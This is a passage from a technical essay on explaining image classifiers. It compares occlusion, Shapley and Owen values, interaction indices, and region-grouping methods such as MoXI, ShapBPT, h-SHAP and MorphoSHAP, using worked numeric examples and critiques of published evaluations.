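The joint contributions defined by Štrumbelj and Kononenko show why the Shapley values are the same in both games. In the redundant game, I(A) and I(B) are 0.8 each, and I(AB) is −0.7 because the pair scores 0.7 less than the sum of the two separate effects. In the synergistic game, I(A) and I(B) are zero and I(AB) is 0.9. The Shapley value adds half of the joint contribution to each region's own effect, which gives 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 in the first game and 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 in the second. Occlusion adds all of it, which gives 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. With only two regions, the summed occlusion results minus the total score equal the joint contribution, which is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 in the first game and 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 in the second. In this respect, occlusion is more informative than the Shapley value, provided that the reader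 also knows the total score.

Equal division also has the awkward consequence that credit depends on how the image is split into regions. In the glove game, the two patches of stripes received 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, and the head received 2/3. If both patches are treated as one region, the score requires the head and the stripes, so each gets 1/2. The stripes' share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the photograph, the classifier and the baseline are the same. The axioms can't prevent this, since they apply only after someone has chosen the regions.

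### When occlusion equals the Shapley value

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single coalition. They write that this estimate is unbiased when the features outside the hidden patch are independent of those inside it. If this were right, a user could check whether occlusion is good enough by studying the statistics of the photographs, without running any other masked images through the classifier.

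The claim is wrong. In the survey's own example of two multiplied inputs, occlusion gave each input 1 and the Shapley value gave each 1/2. That calculation doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so the counterexample holds even when they are independent.

The claim still fails when random draws replace the fixed baseline. Let the two inputs be independent, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and fill a hidden input with a random draw. The average score is 1/4 when both are hidden, 1/2 when one is visible, and 1 when both are visible. Occlusion gives each input 1/2. Each input's Shapley value is 3/8, the average of the score increases from revealing it first (1/4) and second (1/2).

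The discrepancy grows with the number of inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a product of d independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input then has a Shapley value of f(x)/d, where f(x) is the model's output. Hiding any one input reduces the average output to zero, so occlusion gives each of them the full f(x), which is ten times the Shapley value if there are ten inputs. (The paper uses the example to criticise Shapley values, because an input gets the same share even if it is much larger than the others. Occlusion doesn't distinguish between the inputs either.)

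An estimate is unbiased if repeated draws average out at the right value. One marginal contribution from a randomly chosen order would meet this requirement, but occlusion always uses the orders in which the region comes last, so repeating it gives the same answer every time. Independence matters for a different question, because it makes marginal and conditional sampling agree. The survey explains this correctly elsewhere, and its mistake here may have come from confusing the two questions.

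For occlusion to equal the Shapley value, what matters is how the classifier combines the regions. If

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

is the same for every coalition S, the Shapley value of region i is an average of equal numbers, and the occlusion result is one of them. The additive game in the table meets this condition. A model that simply adds up a score for each patch meets it with any fixed baseline, even if the two patches always occur together in the data. With three or more regions, the two methods can also agree by accident, when larger contributions in some coalitions cancel smaller ones in others.

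*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) errs in the opposite direction by stating that leave-one-out values are never Shapley values unless a region matters only when it is added last. But in the additive game, each region contributes 0.45 whether it is added first or last, so the two methods agree. Exact agreement would be surprising for a deep network, though.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) offers a practical way to measure how far a task is from the additive case. Enouen and Liu train a generalized additive model, which computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. If this model is as accurate as the black box, Shapley values should be trustworthy for the task. If it is much less accurate, the black box probably relies on features in combination, and the Shapley values will blur these combinations. Additive models, sometimes with pairs of features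 included, often do very well on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap in accuracy on photographs of birds. The test applies to a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular photograph is affected, but the result suggests that the redundant and synergistic games are closer to real image classification than the additive one is.

### Interaction terms

The obvious remedy is to report the joint contributions as well. For regions i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

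Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

If S contains all the other regions, Δᵢⱼ(S) is the joint effect that PredDiff measures, with the opposite sign. Δᵢⱼ(S) is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. The Shapley interaction index averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over all coalitions S, with the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. The index also equals the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single region, minus the values that i and j would each have if the other were permanently hidden.

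In the two games, the only possible S is the empty coalition, so the interaction is −0.7 for the redundant pair and 0.9 for the synergistic pair. With two regions, the Shapley values and the interaction are enough to recover every score in the table. With more regions they are not enough, because the index is an average. Two patches may be redundant when a third is visible and synergistic when it is not, and the index may then be close to zero. Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this limit for the Faith-SHAP family of indices. An index in this family that covers groups of up to k features is reliable only if there are no interactions within larger groups.

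Recent work has applied the index to models that combine several kinds of input. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates it, with half the usual weight, for every pair of an image patch and a word or part of a word. It interprets a positive number as synergy and a negative one as "conflict or redundancy". Conflict and redundancy are very different, but they can produce the same number. Suppose that region A alone gives a score of 0.8, region B alone gives zero, and both together give 0.1, because B counts strongly against the class. The interaction is −0.7, the same as for the redundant pair, even though B is not a substitute for A.

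*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore adds a separate score for redundancy. A pair scores high if either feature alone is nearly sufficient and showing both neither adds much to the stronger feature's effect nor contradicts it. The redundant pair above would score high, since 0.8 is close to 0.9, and the conflicting pair would not. The method tests only features that already stand out in the attribution maps of two parts of the model, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Some limit like this is hard to avoid, because an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs.

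### Choosing patches as a group

A table of thousands of interactions is not something that a person can read at a glance. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, use interactions to choose a set of patches instead. Their method, MoXI, looks for the k patches that together give the highest score. An exhaustive search is impractical, so MoXI adds one patch at a time:

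1. Start with an image in which every patch is hidden, and reveal the patch that gives the highest score alone.
2. Try each remaining patch beside the first one, and keep the patch that gives the highest score for the pair.
3. Continue in the same way, always judging a new patch together with the ones already chosen.

In the second step, the best patch has the largest sum of its own effect and its interaction with the first patch. A patch that would score highly alone can rank lower because it repeats what is already visible. A second version begins with the complete image and hides patches one by one, each time choosing the patch whose removal lowers the score most.

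Sumiyasu and colleagues explain the need for this with a puzzle in which the score is the sum of the different numbers in a set, so duplicates count once. The set {2, 2, 1} has a score of 3. Each element has a Shapley value of 1, because the two 2s share their contribution, so the three tie in a ranking. If the 2s are changed to 3s, the Shapley values become 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Picking the top two then gives both 3s and a score of 3, while a 3 and the 1 would score 4. MoXI selects a 3 first and then the 1, because the other 3 would add nothing to the score.

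The researchers built a visual version from handwritten digits, with four digits in each picture and the sum of the distinct digits as the label. When half or three-quarters of the picture was visible, the network was more accurate with the patches MoXI chose than with those with the highest Shapley values.

Another test used 1,000 correctly classified photographs, one for each ImageNet class, and a small vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. Hidden patches were removed from the input, so no baseline was needed. With only 4% of the patches visible, about eight of them, the network was right 90% of the time using patches selected with MoXI and 25% of the time using those selected with Shapley values. Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which rely on the network's internal values, reached 2% and 4%. Hiding the 10% of patches selected with the second version of MoXI reduced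 accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout.

The difference between 90% and 25% comes partly from the test's design. MoXI chooses each patch by how revealing it affects the class score, and the test then reveals the patches in that order. Shapley values have a different purpose, and the researchers estimated them from just 200 samples. A fairer comparison is with a reduced version of MoXI that ranks patches by their separate effects and ignores interactions. This version hides patches the same way as the full method and needs no random sampling, but it still did worse. The full method also lowered accuracy most when the researchers covered the chosen patches with noise or artificial fog instead of removing them.

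The two versions of MoXI can produce different maps of the same photograph. For a picture of a duck on the sea, the version that reveals patches selected parts of both the duck and the water, while the version that hides patches selected only the duck. The network evidently could not recognise the duck from a few patches of it without some water, but when it started with the whole picture, removing parts of the duck harmed recognition most. The Shapley map of the same picture highlighted mostly the duck and did not show that the water was needed.

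MoXI is a weaker argument for averaging than its terminology suggests. Sumiyasu and colleagues describe its quantities as special forms of Shapley values and interactions, but each is computed in a single context. The hiding version begins with ordinary single-region occlusion, and the revealing version begins by measuring each patch alone against an empty picture. The result improves because every later step takes account of the patches already chosen, whereas a Shapley value averages over all the sets that might have been chosen instead.

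## The case for attributing to connected regions

Occlusion and Shapley values both require a list of regions chosen in advance, and that choice affects the result, as the glove game showed. Some researchers therefore focus first on choosing the regions. They want each region to be a connected piece of the picture, such as an ear or a wheel, and several also change the Shapley formula to account for larger groupings.

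### Why a single pixel is a poor unit

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If Shapley values divide a score of 0.9 among them, the average share is about 0.00002, a number few people would know how to use.

Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so occluding one of them barely changes the score. Shapley values do give credit to such redundant pixels, but they split it into tiny amounts. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) includes pixel-level Shapley maps for blood smear images of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. The maps contain nonzero values but look empty because single pixels are too small to see at that size.

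Adding up the pixels' Shapley values over an ear generally gives a different result from computing the ear's value as a single region. In the glove game, for example, the stripes got a total of 1/3 as two regions and 1/2 as one.

Larger regions have measurable effects, but their size then influences the map. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods react to their settings, tested sliding-patch occlusion on a tennis ball 19 pixels wide against an empty background. Wider patches highlighted larger areas, which eventually exceeded the size of the ball. A patch much smaller than the object covers too little of it to change the score much, so the map tends to be blank. Changing the patch's width by even one pixel made localisation test results vary, with a standard deviation of about 10% for GoogLeNet and a ResNet.

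Researchers have not agreed on how wide the occluding patch should be. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), only the larger patches produced occlusion maps that focused on the main subject. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a tiger cat and recommends 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Zintgraf and colleagues chose 10. Square patches also don't follow the outlines of objects, so an unimportant pixel beside an eye gets some of the eye's credit. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves that this credit can include interactions in which the pixel takes no part.

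Superpixels avoid some of this because their shapes follow the content of the image. SLIC, a widely used algorithm, describes each pixel by three numbers for colour and two for position. It spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position combined. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions and preserve important object boundaries.

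LIME starts by dividing the image into connected regions called superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that every pixel belongs to exactly one superpixel, and that the number of superpixels depends on both the image and the algorithm. LIME then fits an additive model to the scores of masked images, using superpixels instead of pixels as inputs. If the algorithm puts a white dog's ear in the same superpixel as the snow behind it, LIME can't separate them later.

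### Whether the Shapley axioms suit images

Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that two of the four Shapley axioms, symmetry and dummy, are "fundamentally misaligned" with images. If so, that would be a reason to change the formula as well as the regions.

They argue that two similar-looking pixels can activate different filters in a convolutional network because of their different positions. Two pixels will therefore rarely add the same amount to every coalition. This is probably true, but the symmetry axiom only requires equal attributions for pixels that do. If no two pixels meet that condition, the axiom can't cause a wrong attribution.

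A filter's output may stay the same when one pixel is removed from a coherent region, such as a superpixel, as long as the rest of the region is present. Zhou and colleagues write that if this is true of every pixel in the region, the dummy axiom will assign each of them roughly zero, even though the classifier depends on the region as a whole.

However, this complaint applies to occlusion but not to Shapley values. The axiom covers only a pixel that adds nothing to any coalition, including coalitions that contain none of its neighbours. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 0.9 once any three pixels in a four-pixel region are visible. Hiding one pixel of the complete image doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives all four pixels zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the four is added third raises the score by 0.9. Each pixel is third in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.225,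 and the four values add up to 0.9.

If a region matters, at least one of its pixels isn't a dummy. Adding dummy pixels one at a time never changes the score, so a region made up entirely of dummies can't change it either.

Part of the complaint still holds as an objection to the images that Shapley values average over. In a random coalition of single pixels, the visible pixels are scattered across the frame, and no ear or wheel is intact. Most of the images in the average are like this. Someone who thinks that a classifier's reaction to such images reveals little about how it recognises dogs has a reason to prefer coalitions of whole parts, and can do so without rejecting any axiom.

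### The Owen value on four regions

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who belong to groups, restricts the coalitions in this way. It averages a region's marginal contributions over the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively.

Take a picture with four regions: a zebra's head (1), some grass (2) and two patches of stripes (3 and 4). The groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Four regions can appear in 24 orders. Only eight of them keep both groups together, because either group can come first and each group has two internal orders. In these eight orders, region 1 meets just four coalitions, and it meets each of them twice:

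φ₁ = ¼[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ¼[v({1,2}) − v({2})] + ¼[v({1,3,4}) − v({3,4})] + ¼[v({1,2,3,4}) − v({2,3,4})].

Calculating the Shapley value of region 1 involves adding it to each of eight coalitions. The four missing here, {3}, {4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, each show one patch of stripes without the other.

For any number of groups, He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula as

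φᵢ = Σ_R Σ_S [|R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m!] · [|S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b!] · [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)].

Here m is the number of groups and b is the number of regions in i's group. R is any selection of the other groups, Q is the set of all regions in the selected groups, and S is any selection of the other regions in i's group. The two brackets with factorials are Shapley weights, one for groups and one for regions within a group.

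Now let the score be 0.9 if the head and at least one patch of stripes are visible, and 0 otherwise. This is the glove game with extra players, the patches of grass, that don't affect the score.

| Method and grouping | Head (1) | Grass (2) | Stripes (3) | Stripes (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Owen value, {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
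| Owen value, {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.675 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

When the stripes form one group, the head adds 0 to ∅ and {2}, and 0.9 to {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, for an average of 0.45. The two stripe patches together also get 0.45. As He and colleagues note, a group's total always equals its Shapley value in a game where the players are whole groups. The Owen value can therefore be read as dividing credit first between groups and then within each group.

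In the last row, a poor grouping puts one patch of stripes (region 3) with the head and the other (region 4) with the grass. Region 4 now gets zero, even though regions 3 and 4 have identical effects on the classifier. Region 4 can raise the score only when the head is visible and region 3 is hidden, but this grouping always shows or hides the head and region 3 together when region 4's value is computed.

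Owen gave up this axiom. He and colleagues list the five conditions that characterise the Owen value: efficiency, additivity, symmetry between members of the same group, symmetry between whole groups, and the ordinary dummy axiom. Two regions in different groups can therefore get different values even if they contribute equally to every coalition. Dummies still get zero, as the grass does in every row, so switching to the Owen value does not resolve objections to the dummy axiom.

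Zhou and colleagues propose a different axiom for groups, which requires every region in a group to get zero if the group as a whole never changes the score. The Owen value does not always satisfy this axiom, although they state that it does. Suppose a group has two regions, one that always adds 0.5 to the score and one that always subtracts 0.5. The group as a whole has no effect, so the axiom requires zero for both regions, but the Owen value assigns them 0.5 and −0.5. These values are more informative than two zeros, so the example is a reason to reject the axiom rather than the Owen value.

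Practical methods use several levels, with small groups inside larger ones. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image divided into eight regions. Regions 1 and 2 form a pair, regions 3 and 4 form another, and the two pairs form a group separate from regions 5 to 8. Region 1 can appear with or without region 2, with or without the pair {3, 4}, and with or without the block {5, 6, 7, 8}. This gives eight coalitions of equal weight, compared with 128 for the Shapley value, so the grouping also saves forward passes.

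### Rectangles

The simplest programs group pixels without regard to the content of the picture. SHAP, the software library that implements Lundberg and Lee's method, includes a Partition Explainer that computes Owen values on a tree of regions. For images, the program builds this tree by cutting the frame in half across its longer side, then cutting each half in the same way, and so on. It uses a limited number of forward passes on the rectangles with the largest attributions, so it does not divide every rectangle into single pixels. Users can also supply their own tree.

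According to the library's documentation, one reason to group closely related features is that the group's total credit then doesn't depend on how the classifier behaves when a mask hides only some of them. In the zebra example, the 0.45 for {3, 4} comes only from images that show both patches of stripes or neither. Dividing that credit between the two patches does use images with one patch missing.

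Teneggi and colleagues' method, h-SHAP, divides the image into quadrants. With four regions there are only 16 coalitions, so it can compute the four Shapley values exactly. It discards every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold, divides the remaining ones into quadrants and repeats the calculation, with everything outside the current quadrant hidden. It stops at a minimum size set by the user. It then gives every pixel in the remaining quadrants the same positive number and all other pixels zero, so the final map can't show evidence against a class.

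This procedure assumes that any one relevant part is enough for the classifier. A blood smear, for instance, counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. The result equals the exact Shapley values if this assumption holds and the smallest squares are single pixels. But a single pixel of a cell is not enough to recognise an infection. When Teneggi and colleagues reduced the minimum size to 5 by 5 pixels on a malaria image, the method failed. It worked with somewhat larger squares, even when they were still smaller than the cell.

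An object can also lie across the border between quadrants. The program examines each quadrant separately at the next level, so neither side may contain enough of the object for the classifier to respond. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps, or dividing the image according to its content.

### Regions that follow the picture

ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, lets the content determine the divisions. It builds its tree from the bottom up, starting with every pixel as a separate region. At each step it merges the two adjacent regions for which this product is smallest:

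(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter),

where all three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term favours uniform regions, the area term prevents one region from swallowing the rest, and the perimeter term favours compact outlines. After n − 1 mergers, a single region covers the picture. The program then works down the tree with the same Owen formula as the Partition Explainer, and it too divides the regions with the largest attributions first.

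The researchers expect areas of similar colour and coherent shape to have similar Shapley values, so that a few cuts will isolate the important parts. Unlike LIME, the program can split a region that proves too coarse. In a test on 100 photographs, removing the colour term reduced the best overlap between the maps and the objects' outlines by 24%, and removing the perimeter term reduced it by 4%. The method clearly depends more on colour than on perimeter, so it should have more trouble with objects similar in colour to their background, such as a polar bear on ice.

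Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, use the classifier to group segments. Their method, O-Shap, first finds edges in the image and treats each area enclosed by edges as a small segment. It then runs the classifier on each segment with everything else masked, and merges neighbouring segments that have similar scores. They argue that a group's label must be consistent with the labels of its parts. If a dog's face alone is labelled "dog", a larger segment that contains the face should be too.

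The proof that O-Shap guarantees this treats the score of a merged segment as the average of its parts' scores, but classifier scores don't combine that way. In the zebra example, the head and the stripes each score 0 alone and 0.9 together. The merging rule can also fail to group parts that matter only in combination, which it is supposed to keep together. For example, two halves of a wheel may each score 0 alone, and the rule then treats them as no more similar to each other than to the road beneath them.

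Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, want the regions to be shapes that people can name. For a greyscale picture, their program goes through every possible brightness threshold, collects the connected areas darker or brighter than it, and fills in any holes. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested. The program labels each shape by size and geometry, such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated", so it can explain a prediction in words, for example as supported by a large complex structure and a small circular one.

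MorphoSHAP estimates ordinary Shapley values for the shapes rather than Owen values, and a pixel remains visible if it belongs to at least one visible shape. When shapes are nested, this can give credit to irrelevant pixels. Suppose that an owl's eye is one shape, its whole face is another, and the classifier needs only the eye to reach a score of 0.9. Either shape alone reveals the eye, so each gets 0.45. The final map adds up the values of all shapes that contain a pixel, which gives 0.9 for the eye and 0.45 for the rest of the face.

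The program also never hides the background left over after it chooses its shapes. If a classifier recognises huskies by snow, any snow outside the shapes stays in every masked image and gets no attribution. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture.

The names can also be wrong. On 493 traffic signs with known shapes, the better of two naming programs identified the correct shape in 74% of cases. The summaries for whole classes are harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. In the text, rectangles are the leading shape for 46.2% of street signs, but the figure in the accompanying table is 10%.

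### How ShapBPT performed

Rashid and colleagues ran their main test on 574 photographs from ImageNet-S, a collection in which people have marked the exact outline of each object. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and replaced hidden pixels with grey. To measure how well each map matched the object, they took the map's highest-rated pixels and divided the area these share with the object by the total area the two cover. They also recorded how the class score changed as they revealed or hid pixels in order of attribution.

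ShapBPT ranked at or near the top of 14 methods and settings on every measure. The most informative comparison is with the Partition Explainer's rectangles, because the two methods share the Owen formula, the baseline and the number of forward passes, and differ only in their trees. ShapBPT's colour tree was clearly better at matching objects' outlines, but its advantage in predicting the classifier's behaviour depended on the test. The rectangles did slightly better when the researchers revealed pixels and worse when they hid them. Prabhakaran and colleagues found the same split on ImageNet, averaging over three classifiers. The rectangles scored 0.847 and the colour tree 0.792 on revealing (higher is better), and 0.280 and 0.175 respectively on hiding (lower is better).

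The results also held for some other models. On 621 photographs and a vision transformer called Swin, ShapBPT led on all four measures. The researchers consider vision transformers a hard case because masking parts of an image changes their output less. On 280 images of hazelnuts, for which a separate program had mapped possible defects, ShapBPT located the real defects considerably better than rectangles or LIME did.

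Rashid and colleagues recognise that real classifiers may not use the whole object, so they added a test with an artificial model whose score is the proportion of the object's pixels that are visible. If half the dog is visible, the score is 0.5. The object's outline is the correct answer for this model by construction, and the colour tree beat the rectangles at every number of forward passes tested.

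This test, which the researchers call "fully unbiased", is narrower than it seems. The artificial model just adds up pixels, and according to the SHAP documentation, Owen values equal Shapley values for linear models. With enough forward passes, every tree would give each pixel of the dog the same share and every other pixel zero. The trees differ only because the program stops early and divides each remaining region's value equally among its pixels. If a rectangle contains half a paw and some carpet, the carpet gets part of the credit. The test shows that the colour tree isolates an object faster, which is valuable, but it can't show whether the grouping improves attributions when regions interact.

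In the user study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four pictures, from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction. All had a technical background in machine learning, and none knew which method produced which map. They put ShapBPT first in 41 of 80 rankings, or 51%, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM, 10% for LIME and 6% for the rectangles. The rectangles came last in 38 rankings.

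The preference for the colour tree over the rectangles is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00008). Its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME do not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The study used only four pictures, of a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench, so it is also hard to know whether the result extends to cluttered scenes. Rashid and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary. Participants said they liked clear maps with little noise or blur. They could not check which map was right about the classifier, so the study measures how maps look to people, not how accurate they are.

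### What the other comparisons add

MorphoSHAP's user study was larger, with 43 participants and 150 photographs. Each participant saw part of a picture, cut out according to one of four methods, and tried to name the object. They named it correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with the Partition Explainer. The visible area was always the size of MorphoSHAP's most important shape, so the methods were compared at equal area, but that area was based on MorphoSHAP's output. When asked which map was clearest and most accurate, participants chose MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time and ShapBPT 24.6%.

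Both studies suggest that people like regions with definite edges and dislike rectangles. But asking people to name the object in a cut-out tests whether they can recognise it. If a classifier relied on the background, an accurate method would cut out the background, and it would score poorly because people would struggle to name the object.

O-Shap's results are less consistent. On ImageNet-S with a ResNet-50, its average overlap with the outlines was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP, 0.22 for h-SHAP and 0.18 for occlusion. But SHAP agreed better with the rectangular boxes drawn around objects, scoring 0.61 to O-Shap's 0.47. Zhou and colleagues compared their segmentation with SHAP's rectangles and with SLIC superpixels by showing example maps, but their table of scores includes neither variant. The scores therefore don't show how much of any benefit comes from their groups and how much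 from the Owen formula.

### The trouble with outlines

Overlap with an object's outline is a questionable measure for all of these methods. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads, and the head takes up a fifth of the dog. A map that marks exactly the head has an overlap of 0.2. A map that spreads the same credit over the whole dog has an overlap of 1, although four-fifths of what it marks is irrelevant. If the classifier relies on snow, an accurate map might not overlap the animal at all.

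Rashid and colleagues reply that a mismatch between outlines and what the model has learned should not bias the comparison, since all methods face the same conditions. But the mismatch can favour ShapBPT, because its regions end where colours change, which is often at an object's outline. Once any part of the dog receives credit, a coarse region may extend that credit to the dog's edge, whereas a rectangle will extend it past the edge. This raises ShapBPT's score whether or not the classifier used the whole dog. In discussing face images, Rashid and colleagues themselves call the outlines "a weak approximation" of what the model learned.

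A fairer test needs images in which the evidence is known. Teneggi and colleagues trained a network to detect crosses in synthetic images of scattered geometric shapes. The network was right more than 99% of the time, and the shapes were placed independently, so only the crosses could have indicated the correct label. A map that marks the crosses therefore shows what the classifier used as well as where the crosses are. The maps from h-SHAP matched the crosses better than those from the other methods, including the Partition Explainer. However, the test suited h-SHAP because one cross was enough for a positive label, as the method assumes.

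The same researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, and the maps from every method they tested degraded badly. This test is a useful check on methods that follow outlines, because if a map still traces the dog when the classifier is random, the outline comes from the segmentation program.

Even when the outlines are irrelevant, the grouping affects the attributions. In the zebra example, moving one patch of stripes into the group with the grass changed the patch's attribution from 0.225 to 0, with the same classifier, photograph and baseline. MorphoSHAP is similarly sensitive in practice. Its score for revealing regions fell from 0.875 to 0.737 when Prabhakaran and colleagues used four size bands for the shapes instead of eight.

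Defenders of connected regions can fairly answer that using a grid of squares or a list of single pixels is also a choice. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the choice of unit should be "a central design decision" for this reason. The Partition Explainer accepts any tree, so a user can test how much the choice matters by running it with rectangles and then with a colour tree, keeping the baseline the same. In the zebra example, the head has the largest attribution under both groupings, but the claim that region 4 is irrelevant holds under only one, so that claim depends on the grouping.

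## Should a region's effect in the full image outweigh its average effect?

Occlusion and the Shapley value can give the same region attributions of opposite sign because they measure its effect with different parts of the image visible. Both are semivalues, attributions that take a weighted average of a region's effect over sets of other visible regions and differ only in the weights.

### One scale for several methods

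Let r_k be region i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of exactly k other regions. In a picture with n regions, k runs from 0 to n − 1. A semivalue is a weighted average of these numbers,

φᵢ = w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + … + wₙ₋₁rₙ₋₁,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which uses semivalues to measure the worth of training examples, lists several standard choices of weights. The table adds the region's effect alone.

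| Weights | Result |
|---|---|
| All on k = n − 1 | Occlusion |
| All on k = 0 | The region's effect alone against the baseline |
| 1/n on every size | Shapley value |
| In proportion to the number of coalitions of each size | Banzhaf value |

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, and most coalitions are of middling size. In a picture of 64 patches, about 95% of the coalitions that a patch can join contain between 24 and 39 of the other 63, so nearly complete images have very little effect on the value.

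A formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972 relates these choices through a single parameter, t. Let f(t) be the expected marginal contribution of region i when each of the other regions is shown independently with probability t. Then f(0) is the region's effect alone, f(1) is the occlusion result and f(½) is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average of f(t) over all t from 0 to 1, as Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) explain in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

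Fumagalli and colleagues call the effect alone "pure", the Shapley value "partial" and the occlusion result "full". The names refer to how much of the joint contributions each one includes. In one of their examples, the score is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose all three inputs equal 1 and the baseline is 0. The pure effect of the first input is 1, because every product is zero when the others are hidden. Its full effect, which occlusion measures, is 3, because hiding it also sets both products to zero. Its partial effect, the Shapley value, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. A semivalue multiplies each joint contribution by the probability that the other regions involved are already visible when region i is revealed. For a product of three inputs, that probability is 0 for the pure effect, 1/3 for the Shapley value, 1/4 for the Banzhaf value and 1 for occlusion.

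The sign can change between the pure and full effects in a trained model too. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and measured its score for how positive the sentence was. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, presumably because it softens a criticism only when the criticism is present.

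The choice of weights matters only if r_k changes with k. The difference between r_{k+1} and r_k equals the average interaction between region i and another region when k further regions are visible. A region's effect therefore falls as more regions are revealed if, on average, it is redundant or in conflict with them. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) sorts interactions by the number of further regions visible, and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks have the most difficulty learning interactions for which this number is intermediate. If so, a region's effect may change mostly when few or nearly all of the other regions are visible.

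In photographs, a region's effect probably changes a lot depending on which other regions are visible. In Enouen and Liu's bird test, a ResNet-50 identified the species correctly 65.0% of the time and the additive model 33.2%. Using blocks of 3 by 3 patches raised the additive model's accuracy only to 46.8%.

### The case for unequal weights

Every semivalue satisfies the Shapley axioms other than efficiency. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), adding efficiency forces the weights to be equal. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, point out that ranking features doesn't require efficiency, because doubling every attribution violates efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged.

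They tested the weights on a linear model with 100 equally correlated inputs. They revealed the inputs in order of attribution and added up the prediction error remaining at each step, so a lower total is better. With a correlation of 0.6, the total was 1.49 for the occlusion ranking and 1.65 for the Shapley ranking. Their own method, which tries a set of weightings and keeps the one with the lowest total, reached 0.77. Its total can't be higher than the Shapley value's, because the set includes the equal weights that produce the Shapley value.

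Kwon and Zou nevertheless warn against putting all the weight on the largest coalitions, because a region's contribution to those was the hardest to estimate. The warning applies less to ordinary occlusion. Kwon and Zou used conditional sampling, so they had to estimate v(S) itself. With a fixed baseline, two forward passes give a region's occlusion result exactly.

Liu and colleagues also found that equal weights were often not the best for ranking features. When they removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model, using the exact Shapley ranking reduced the model's performance the most in only one of four settings. But retraining lets a model adapt to the loss of a feature, so the result may not apply to a fixed classifier tested on masked photographs.

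### Regions that help and then hurt

Nagarajan and colleagues make a more specific case against averaging. They define a contextual distractor as a region D that lowers the class score by at least some amount γ when added to the rest of the image:

v(N) − v(N ∖ D) ≤ −γ.

By this definition, a contextual distractor is any region with a sufficiently negative occlusion result. If the region also raises the score when little else is visible, its average effect may be positive, and a Shapley map will then show it as support for the class.

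Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give an example with six players, which can stand for six regions of an image. Four useful regions add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. The score rises by another 60 only when all four useful regions are visible and both distractors are hidden. The full image scores 50, and hiding both distractors raises the score to 100.

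Each distractor has a Shapley value of 3. It adds 5 in nearly every order, and it removes the bonus only if it appears fifth, right after the four useful regions. This happens in 1 in 30 orders, which lowers its average by 60/30 = 2.

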